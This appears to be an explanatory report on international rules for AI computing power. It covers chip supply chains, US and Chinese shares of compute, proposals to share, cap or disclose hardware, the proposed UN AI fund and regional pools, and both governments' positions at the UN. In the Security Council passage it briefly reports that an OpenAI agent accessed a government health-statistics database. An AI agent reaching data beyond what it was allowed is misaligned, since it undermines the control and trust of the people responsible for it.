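# Why international agreements on AI computing power have struggled, and what the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance can achieve

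## AI computing power, who holds it, and three kinds of international rule

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips that companies install in data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands. Governments, researchers and UN bodies have proposed international rules that would share this hardware with countries that have little, cap it, or require its holders to report what they have. No agreement on such rules binds both the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI hardware. The broadest forum for the subject is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

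### What the hardware does

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a huge number of examples, and running the model applies the finished weights to a new question. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip has circuits dedicated to that operation, with fast memory beside them. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and produces most of the published statistics on it.

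A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data centre in FLOP per second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes Colossus, the fastest known system in March 2025, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and a theoretical maximum speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or 10¹⁵ per chip. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but real training runs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The hardware cost about $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", multiples of one widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

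Hardware is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has a dataset or code can copy it at almost no cost. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member scientific panel (the Panel), notes that developers cannot revoke access to a model's weights once they have published them. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, sellers can refuse to deliver them, and a chip installed in one country cannot be installed in another at the same time. Few firms can make them. For reasons like these, Pilz and colleagues, citing earlier work, treat compute as a possible tool of governance as well as a driver of AI progress.

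These advantages are partial in practice. Counting chips requires company records, but cloud providers treat the number and location of their chips as highly confidential, according to research covered by TIME. Customs records can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

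A different weakness of exclusion is that chips are easier to withhold than the computing power they provide. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that users don't need to have the chips on site, because they can "dial in remotely". Chinese customers can rent machines outside China, and US rules generally allowed this when Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling.

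### The supply chain and who has leverage over it

The chain starts with design. Nvidia dominates this step, and the United Nations Panel lists it among the firms with 80% or more of the world market for their part of the chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 60%, because it measures Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The leading designers are American, so the US government can decide by law where their products go.

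Chip designers do not usually make their own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, which gives Taiwan leverage over fabrication and makes the whole industry vulnerable to a crisis there. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, so a Dutch export decision can determine which countries are able to build an advanced chip factory.

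Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The three largest makers have over 60% of this market, the Panel reports. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. A lack of memory can hold back a country even if it has designed its own processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory. Advanced packaging, which assembles processor and memory into one unit, can also limit supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks it alongside processors and memory.

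Most users rent computing time from cloud companies rather than own chips, and the American position is strong here too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

China's leverage is in raw materials, at the opposite end of the chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originate there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. No state has every step within its borders, but some depend on others more heavily. The United States also dominates several inputs to chip manufacturing abroad, and has used that position to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Epoch AI estimates that China is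 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### National shares

On 7 July 2026, the second day of the Geneva Dialogue, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica co-chaired a session on safe and trustworthy AI. According to the United Nations transcript of *Thematic discussion 3*, she told delegates that the United States held roughly 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. A cluster is a group of chips that work together as one machine.

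The figure came from the Panel's report, which the United Nations (2026) had released six days earlier. UN News (2026) also reported it as a recent estimate. The Panel had taken it from Pilz and colleagues, who published it in April 2025 as an estimate for March 2025, so it was sixteen months old when delegates heard it.

Pilz and colleagues calculated the national shares from 470 AI supercomputers they found in public sources. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of the day, and estimated that their data captured only 10–20% of world capacity. They also counted machines by location. A cluster in Virginia may serve customers in Europe, and a cluster in Malaysia may belong to an American firm, so the data don't fully support saying that a country "held" its share.

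The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, the US systems in the sample were almost five times as powerful as the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents, the US total was 850,000 and the Chinese total was 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight. The gap is larger in this unit because the conversion favours chips that can also compute in a faster 8-bit format.

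Epoch AI, which maintains the same dataset, gave nearly identical shares in newer figures for May 2025. In October 2026 it published an estimate that used a different method, tracking chips through customs and production records.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues (the Geneva figure) | March 2025 | Known clusters, by location | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
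| Epoch AI, cluster data | May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | about three-quarters | 15% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | Chips, by the country where they ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The American share is nearly the same under both methods, which is a good reason to trust it. The Chinese share is much less certain, and its fall from 15% to 10% may reflect the change of method more than any change in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because little information about the country's data centres is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted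 Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity.

These numbers go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the American, Chinese and European systems behind the Geneva figure add up to roughly 6% of that. Spending suggests that American dominance will continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected almost $1 trillion of spending on clusters worldwide in 2026, with some $670 billion of it, about 2% of US GDP, coming from the largest US technology companies.

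Governments own very little of this hardware. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' sample in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. A country's compute therefore usually means privately owned hardware on its territory, and states that agree on a rule have to apply it to those companies through national law.

### Access, limit and disclosure rules

A compute norm is an expectation or rule that states share about who may have AI hardware, how much of it, or what they must disclose about it. Such norms come in three kinds:

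- An **access rule** obliges or encourages those who have hardware to share it with those who lack it, for example through donated machine time or a common fund.
- A **limit rule** caps the amount of hardware that anyone may build or use, or attaches conditions to it.
- A **disclosure rule** requires states or firms to report hardware or large training runs, or to accept inspection.

One agreement can contain more than one kind of rule. For instance, a cap on data centres would probably need a disclosure rule too, since nobody could otherwise tell whether states were complying with the cap.

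A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, while a norm can be based on just a declaration or a habit that states have come to expect of one another. UN General Assembly resolutions often express norms without legally obliging any member state to act on them.

A rule is multilateral if it is open to all or nearly all states on common terms. A club admits only selected states and makes rules for its members, sometimes to affect outsiders. One example is Pax Silica, a US-led group of states concerned with the AI supply chain. A deal between two states is bilateral, however important they are.

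Subordination means that a state accepts the power of an outside body or a treaty to limit, inspect or reallocate its own AI hardware. The term implies no criticism, because a state can enter this legal position freely and for good reasons. In ordinary cooperation, a government may share machines, money or information, but it still decides what happens to its hardware. The difference is clearest when a government changes its mind, because only a cooperating government can simply stop.

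### Three test cases

Suppose a rich state donates a supercomputer to a poor one. The gift provides access, but a single gift is not a norm because it creates no expectation that anyone will give again. A standing pledge by many states to donate machine time would be an access rule, and it would be multilateral if every country could apply on the same terms. The donor is not subordinate to anybody as long as it chooses what to give, but it would be if an international fund could order it to hand over capacity against its will. The recipient may come to depend heavily on the donor for parts and support, and the United Nations Panel warns of the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". Under the definition above, this is dependence on a supplier and not subordination, because no outside body or treaty has acquired authority over the recipient's machines.

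Another rule might require developers to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, which Colossus at its theoretical maximum would have reached in about six days. This counts as a disclosure rule only if states agree on it together, since a requirement that one country adopts alone is domestic regulation. It does not limit training, because developers may go ahead once they have reported. If they needed permission first, it would become a limit rule. Whether it involves subordination depends on the powers of whoever receives the reports. A government that collects reports from its own companies and shares a summary abroad is cooperating with other governments. One that must admit foreign inspectors to check the reports has accepted subordination, at least for the sites they can visit.

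An export licence, which is a government's permission for a company to sell a controlled product abroad, is harder to classify. Refusing one reduces the hardware that another country can obtain, so the effect resembles that of a limit rule. But a licence that one state issues under its own law is not a norm, because the importing country has agreed to nothing. The conditions can also concern the exporter's own market. Under a US rule on sales to China, officials had to refuse a licence if the order would divert chips from American customers, as the Institute for Progress explains. When several producing states coordinate their refusals, they form a supplier club, and their common policy is a limit rule that mostly affects non-members. The importing country is constrained but not subordinate in the sense used here, because it never accepted the club's authority.

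### Which kinds states have tried

Most efforts so far concern access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points to coalitions that pool computing resources, including the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the Panel mentions as one way to pay for shared capacity. These schemes differ a good deal in size and ambition, and most are voluntary.

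Disclosure rules have advanced mainly in national and regional law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The UN has never adopted a rule limiting AI hardware, either as a treaty or as a non-binding common standard.

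## Rules on access: proposals to share computing power

Proposals for access rules start from the concentration of AI hardware in the United States and China. But concentration alone does not show that anyone owes anyone else a share. The usual argument for sharing has four premises:

1. AI brings large benefits to countries that can use it.
2. A country needs compute to obtain those benefits.
3. Markets will not supply enough compute to the poorest countries.
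4. Those who hold compute have a duty to share it, or at least an interest in doing so.

If the last premise is true because holders of computing power have a duty to share it, states without hardware are owed access, but if sharing is only in the holders' interest, they have a reason to share only for as long as it suits them.

### The benefits of AI and the compute they require

In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses from precision agriculture to medical diagnosis. He warned that countries without AI capacity could become only consumers of systems designed elsewhere or providers of resources for them.

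The UN scientific Panel was more cautious in a November 2026 brief, calling the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models, the most capable systems, "uncertain", according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The clearest benefits come from narrower tools. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* notes in its summary that AI applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already delivered documented benefits. So the first premise is fairly secure, but the best evidence for it concerns systems that usually need much less compute than frontier models.

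Many people can also benefit from AI without any chips in their country. A farmer with a phone can ask a chatbot about a crop disease, and the computation may run on another continent. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI argued at a 2025 panel discussion that AI inside widely used services such as WhatsApp could help people immediately, while countries build infrastructure over the longer term. The Panel found that developers can also adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented compute and local data, and that investment is scarcest for the data.

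Supporters of access reply that using a service is different from having a say in how it works. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official who chaired a working group on AI resources, reported that most countries he consulted wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it. For example, AI models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A foreign company may see little profit in fixing these problems. Local developers could fix them, though the Panel's findings suggest that rented machines would often be enough for this work.

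The better argument for local hardware is security of supply. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues warn in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* that a small number of providers can restrict or withdraw access. This concern has some basis in experience. The US administration restricted access to advanced models in 2026, and calls for India to develop its own systems grew, even though Washington later lifted the restrictions. Local chips would keep running after such a decision, but they would still depend on foreign suppliers for parts and replacements. They would therefore give a country time to respond more than independence.

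There are few estimates of how much computing power countries without their own hardware need. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology executive, gave one at India's AI summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports her figure of 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for Africa. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most common type of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so only about 285 chips running nonstop would supply that amount.

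That is surprisingly small. Gitau added that Africa had access to about 5% of it, which would be around 14 chips. The figures probably cover only researchers, start-ups and public projects, not commercial data centres. They also measure demand at a time when few people have the skills and data to use more. Even if the real need is 20 times larger, it is still far below what a frontier developer uses. A country needs some compute to develop AI for itself, but this evidence doesn't support a claim to anything like an equal share.

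### What markets supply and why holders might share

Guterres's 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and connectivity, few experts and little structured data. Investors generally avoid them because the expected return is too low for the risk. The report recommends a small amount of local compute for these countries, supplemented by cloud services, with both funded by domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid.

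Existing public and philanthropic money doesn't close the gap. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. According to the United Nations report, even if this fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states in other regions, and several funds had no clear source of money. At the 2025 panel, Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecommunications regulator, pointed out that the gap can keep widening because investment goes to places that already have compute.

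One objection is that countries often lack money, electricity or engineers rather than chips, and donated hardware won't solve that. Cloud companies will rent machines to most customers who can pay. Gitau's own work supports this objection. Nigeria ranks highest on her index of compute demand, but its power supply and institutions make investment difficult. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest AI partnership Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that are underused because nobody has the data, models or staff to run anything useful on them. Digital Watch also reports that Vilas Dhar, a foundation president, doubted whether poor countries should put compute ahead of basic needs such as energy.

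Markets fail to serve the poorest countries, but this is a better argument for subsidies than for a right to hardware. Subsidies for renting computing power would help wherever there are people to use it, but other places need training and electricity first.

Guterres argued that those who hold computing power would benefit from helping poorer countries, calling it "an investment in shared prosperity" because neglected regions will become new markets. But that return is distant and uncertain, and a company that trains engineers in a poor country may see them become a competitor's customers. The cost is immediate because AI chips already have paying customers. Lau-Schindewolf told the 2025 panel that the problem goes beyond unequal access: "everyone needs more."

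A duty to share computing power would apply even when sharing brings no profit. It could rest on the principle that those who can prevent serious disadvantage with little sacrifice should do so. It could also rest on fairness, if other countries supply the data and minerals that AI requires but get few of the benefits. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is enough to show that the help should take the form of computing power. Someone who accepts a duty to help poor countries may think that the same money would do more good if spent on vaccines or given as cash. In addition, companies own most of the hardware, and it is unclear how a duty between states would apply to them without national legislation. The UN financing plans make every contribution voluntary, so they do not depend on settling these questions.

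### The UN fund and the missing money

On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311 without a vote. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and encouraged states to help developing countries build AI capacity. Agreement was easier because it set no amount of money or hardware that anyone had to provide.

Two months later, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres had appointed, proposed a new global fund. The group concluded that no existing global fund had the size and mandate to "put a floor under the AI divide". The new fund would take public and private donations and spend them in countries with few resources of their own. The group also proposed a network of centres to provide researchers with expertise, training data and computing power, as GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* describes.

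Governments took up a weaker form of the idea in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital policy. They asked Guterres only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this request, marks the milestone as completed because he submitted his report, but the milestone did not require anyone to contribute.

The report proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for a fund to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. At tier 1, universities or government institutions have basic compute and some early applications are running. The fund would support skills, data, models and a national strategy as well as compute. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments.

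Guterres suggested several ways to raise the money besides ordinary donations:

- **Transaction contributions.** Large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions.
- **Bonds.** Donors would make long-term pledges, and investors would advance the money against them, as they have done for vaccines.
- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

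The transaction proposal shows how much these plans depend on goodwill, because technology companies could decline to take part. To raise $3 billion, platforms would have to include $30 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.01%, or $6 trillion at 0.05%. The report's precedent is an airline ticket charge for Unitaid, a global health organisation. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, still less than $3 billion, even though the governments that adopted it made it compulsory.

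At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of his range. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him as saying this was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". The largest US technology companies were expected to spend about $670 billion on AI clusters that year, so the target equalled less than two days of their spending.

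The fund is still only a proposal. Neither the 2025 report nor the UN news report of 23 November 2026, carried by allAfrica, mentions any pledges, and the latter describes the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking pledges.

A new AI fund would also have to compete with older UN programmes for a shrinking budget. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", and describes record unpaid contributions and a sharp fall in development aid. But tight public finances do not explain why private donors have been absent, since AI companies are growing richer.

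The network of centres has made more progress, perhaps because it costs its members less. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions by February 2026. The network opened in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the first Global Dialogue, with members from 19 countries and organisations, including institutions from China, India, Germany, Brazil and Kenya. *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), an announcement by Fudan University in China, which helped to organise the network, lists joint courses, academic exchange and wider use of open computing and data among the next steps. The members have agreed on a framework for cooperation, but the announcement does not specify how much computing power any of them will share.

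### Public pools and coalitions

India has a more concrete scheme at home. Its national AI programme aims to make more than 38,000 GPUs available as public infrastructure. Private providers run the GPUs, and the government subsidises the price for approved users. If every GPU ran all year, the pool would supply about 333 million GPU-hours, over 130 times Gitau's figure for Africa. However, foreign researchers have no general right to use it.

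India's proposal for other countries was much looser. The working group Garg chaired with Kenya and Egypt designed a platform called MAITRI, short for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Countries could use it to share compute, data and models, and adapt it to their own laws. The platform is voluntary and non-binding, so India can offer it without promising any of its 38,000 chips.

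In 2026, Bioni and colleagues asked the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, for much more. They proposed "enforceable guarantees" of access to compute, data, models and platforms, with binding rights and clauses to ensure that supply continues. They also called for a shared compute cluster for public-interest research, which could later grow into a joint effort to build frontier models. Of the main proposals, this one comes closest to requiring subordination, because a real guarantee would stop the United States, a G7 member, from cutting off a partner whenever it wished. But the proposal names no court or other body to enforce the guarantees, and as a recommendation from researchers it binds no government. The joint frontier project would also be a club, since it is for "like-minded economies".

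Other coalitions try to pool what their members already have. In the European Union, researchers and companies can apply for time on supercomputers that the Union and its member states finance together. The Union has a common budget and common law, so it can settle who pays and who gets time, which looser groups cannot. Chatham House points to Brazil's joint research projects and to Africa's AI factory initiative, which develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Local pricing itself helps access, since a fall in the exchange rate can make a cloud service priced in dollars unaffordable.

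The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models if they pooled compute, talent and data. This aim differs from providing the poorest countries with a minimum amount of compute. A coalition that wants to compete at the frontier needs as many chips as it can get, so it has less reason to give any away.

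There are several newer initiatives. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing a joint programme in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). UNDP has also made compute a priority of an agreement with the mobile industry association GSMA (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants proposed regional GPU pools that would give countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* calls inclusive access to computing capacity essential for climate action, but states that its objectives "create no new obligations".

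These efforts make a minimum level of access more plausible than it was in 2024. But there is still no multilateral access rule, because no broad group of states has promised a given amount of compute to countries that qualify for it. In Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, argues that small coalitions are the realistic starting point and that they can build trust around a particular approach, then expand it through multilateral bodies. Compute pools could grow this way, but only if existing members accept newcomers that need compute and have little hardware to contribute.

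### Why chips are harder to share than vaccines or software

Fabro Steibel, who directs the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, has proposed a "Gavi for AI", modelled on the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. As he described Gavi, one group handles the money, another decides what to buy, and a third decides how to distribute the vaccines. By his figures, Gavi now accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year, which gives it great power to negotiate prices.

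An AI fund would start with much less bargaining power. Even if it spent its entire $3 billion on hardware in one year, it would be a minor customer, and a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to offer it a discount. Pooled purchasing may work better with cloud companies, which sometimes have idle machines. Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian philanthropies, suggested combining demand to get better prices from cloud companies.

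Software is much easier to share than computing time, because another copy of an open model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from its owner. An hour on a chip, like a vaccine dose, can go to only one user. But a person needs only a few doses of most vaccines, and protection can last for years. Computing time has to be supplied again every hour, and the people running a successful project usually want more of it. Vaccination can also protect the donor's population by reducing the spread of disease, while a donor of computing time gets no comparable protection.

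Hardware loses value quickly as well. Quarterly sales of AI computing power double about every nine months, so a donated pool equal to 1% of one quarter's sales would equal about 0.06% of a quarter's sales three years later. The old chips could still run small models for a health service, for example, but they would be much less useful for catching up with leading developers, and the recipient would have to find money to replace them.

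Advanced chips can come with legal conditions. A US export licence may specify who can use them, where and for what purpose, and the recipient may need permission to pass them on. A regional pool with users from a dozen countries could have difficulty meeting these terms. The donor could instead keep the chips in its own country and let others use them remotely. This is simpler, but it allows the donor to switch off access. The nuclear fuel bank was a response to a similar fear of interrupted supply, but stored fuel does not become outdated as fast as chips do.

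Distance is a problem for only some uses of shared compute. Seow argued that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays matter for some live services and for splitting one training run between sites, but they hardly affect a researcher who sends a job to a remote cluster and collects the result the next day. Laws that require data to stay in the country are a more serious obstacle, because a faster connection does not remove them.

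### What a pool of 10,000 accelerators would cost

Suppose a group of states wanted a shared pool of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips). The hardware in xAI's Colossus, a useful guide to the cost, works out at about $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The other prices below are round assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and supporting hardware | 10,000 × $35,000 | $350 million |
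| Building, power supply and cooling | 15 megawatts × $12 million | $180 million |
| Electricity | 15 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $13 million a year |

The pool would cost about $530 million to build. Newer accelerators are faster but more expensive, and at $50,000 each they would raise the total to $680 million, not counting any increase in power needs. The $3 billion fund could pay for four or five such pools if it bought nothing else. Each pool would draw as much power as 12,500 households, by the same conversion used for Colossus, and would seriously strain a weak grid.

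This machine would be small by the standards of large AI developers, with 5% of the chips and power draw that Colossus had in March 2025. The largest data centres have since grown towards one gigawatt, more than 60 times the pool's 15 megawatts.

The pool could still complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the notification threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 29 days if each chip ran at 40% of a theoretical 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But a run of that size would use every chip, so hospitals, universities and start-ups in all the member countries would have to wait a month. The members would need to agree in advance on who goes first.

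The pool's value for money depends mostly on how much it is used. If the chips last five years and the building fifteen, the pool costs about $95 million a year, excluding staff and repairs. That is $1.08 per chip-hour at full use and about $2.20 at half use. If demand came only from Africa, which Gitau estimated at 2.5 million hours a year, each hour would cost $38. Renting those hours at an assumed $3 each would cost $7.5 million a year. Canadian official Alisson O'Beirne told the 2025 panel that Canada and the United Kingdom had already committed $10 million, more than that yearly rental cost, to a project on an "equal compute network".

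On these figures, renting computing time is a much cheaper way to meet the needs measured so far. A pool becomes worthwhile if demand grows to many times that level, or if members are willing to pay extra for machines that a foreign supplier cannot switch off.

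## What the United States and China refuse and what they accept

Any rule on access, limits or disclosure would depend mainly on the United States and China, because most AI hardware is on their territory. Both governments have supported UN texts on the benefits of AI, but neither has accepted an outside authority over its own chips. It is easy to treat this as a single refusal, but a state can refuse four different things:

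- **A forum.** The state will not let a particular body, such as the UN, decide the matter.
- **A limit.** It will not accept a cap or conditions on the hardware it builds or uses.
- **Inspection.** It will not let outsiders check its chips, data centres or training runs.
- **Redistribution.** It will not accept that other countries have a claim on its hardware or computing time.

A government that rejects the UN as a forum might still accept a limit it negotiates with a rival, while one that praises the UN might expect it never to interfere with its data centres. A government that never mentions inspectors may oppose them or may have had no reason to address the question. American officials have stated most of their refusals openly, but China's are harder to establish because they often have to be inferred from what its officials leave out.

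### The United Nations as a forum

American opposition to the UN as a forum is recent. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. According to Sierra Leone's foreign minister, cited in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), 120 states co-sponsored it and all 193 members joined the consensus. The resolution asked countries to design, test and deploy AI systems in line with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That December, the United States made a ministerial briefing on AI a "signature event" of its month as president of the Security Council, according to a United Nations transcript.

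Neither step gave anyone authority over American hardware, and the resolution contained only non-binding principles. After Biden left office, the United States was no longer willing to use the UN even for principles.

President Donald Trump's administration objected in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.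 Kratsios placed his hopes in citizens, statesmen and the "independence and sovereignty of nations".

US officials repeated their opposition to global AI governance throughout 2026. On 25 June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urged partner countries to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China was then setting up, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

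A day later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models. France had called the meeting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

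Even so, the United States has not boycotted these discussions. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level" and reports that she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser suggests that Washington gave the meeting low priority. But Kratsios's warning about "drift" makes sense only if Washington accepts some dialogue, while refusing any forum that has authority over AI or might acquire it.

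China, unlike the United States, supports the UN's role in governing AI. At the Council meeting of September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, backed the UN in "playing a central role in global AI governance" and welcomed the creation of the Dialogue and the Panel. In Geneva, Ambassador Jia Guide asked governments to uphold the UN as "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

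Chinese officials object instead to rules written by small groups. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not determine how AI is governed. He also opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024). Yet China has been building a smaller organisation of its own, WAICO, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China supports the UN, but the UN has never made a decision about Chinese data centres, so it is unclear whether China would obey one.

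In September 2025, Russia's representative doubted that AI as a general subject fell within the Security Council's mandate for peace and security, and said that Western states were over-represented among the Council's 15 members. The complaint about membership would not apply to the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Russia also warned that a race to outpace rivals without matching work on safety could threaten humanity's future, as an arms race could. Russia's consent matters less to a rule on compute, though, because countries other than the United States and China have less than a fifth of the hardware between them.

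### Limits on hardware

In his General Assembly speech, Trump said of AI, "I'm not going to stifle growth," and predicted that it would be bigger than the industrial revolution. His position went against several leaders of American AI companies, who had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. He said the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice. When he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that week, he said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is," according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

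The administration takes a similar approach at home. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order explicitly says it does not create a mandatory licence or permit. Since the administration does not require US companies to get permission, it is unlikely to let an international body require it.

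These statements concern AI regulation in general, and none mentions a cap on chips or data centres. But such a cap would be hard to reconcile with them, because it is one of the most direct ways to slow AI development. The United States does limit hardware for others, through export controls on the chips that China can buy, so its objection is to others setting limits on American hardware rather than to limits in general.

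Chinese officials talk more readily about restraint, but mainly in how countries use AI. Ma told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control and asked major countries to take a "prudent and responsible approach" to military applications to prevent an arms race. He did not propose a ceiling on computing power. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described the military use of AI as an irreversible trend and said China gives priority to preventing risks, according to Fudan University (2026).

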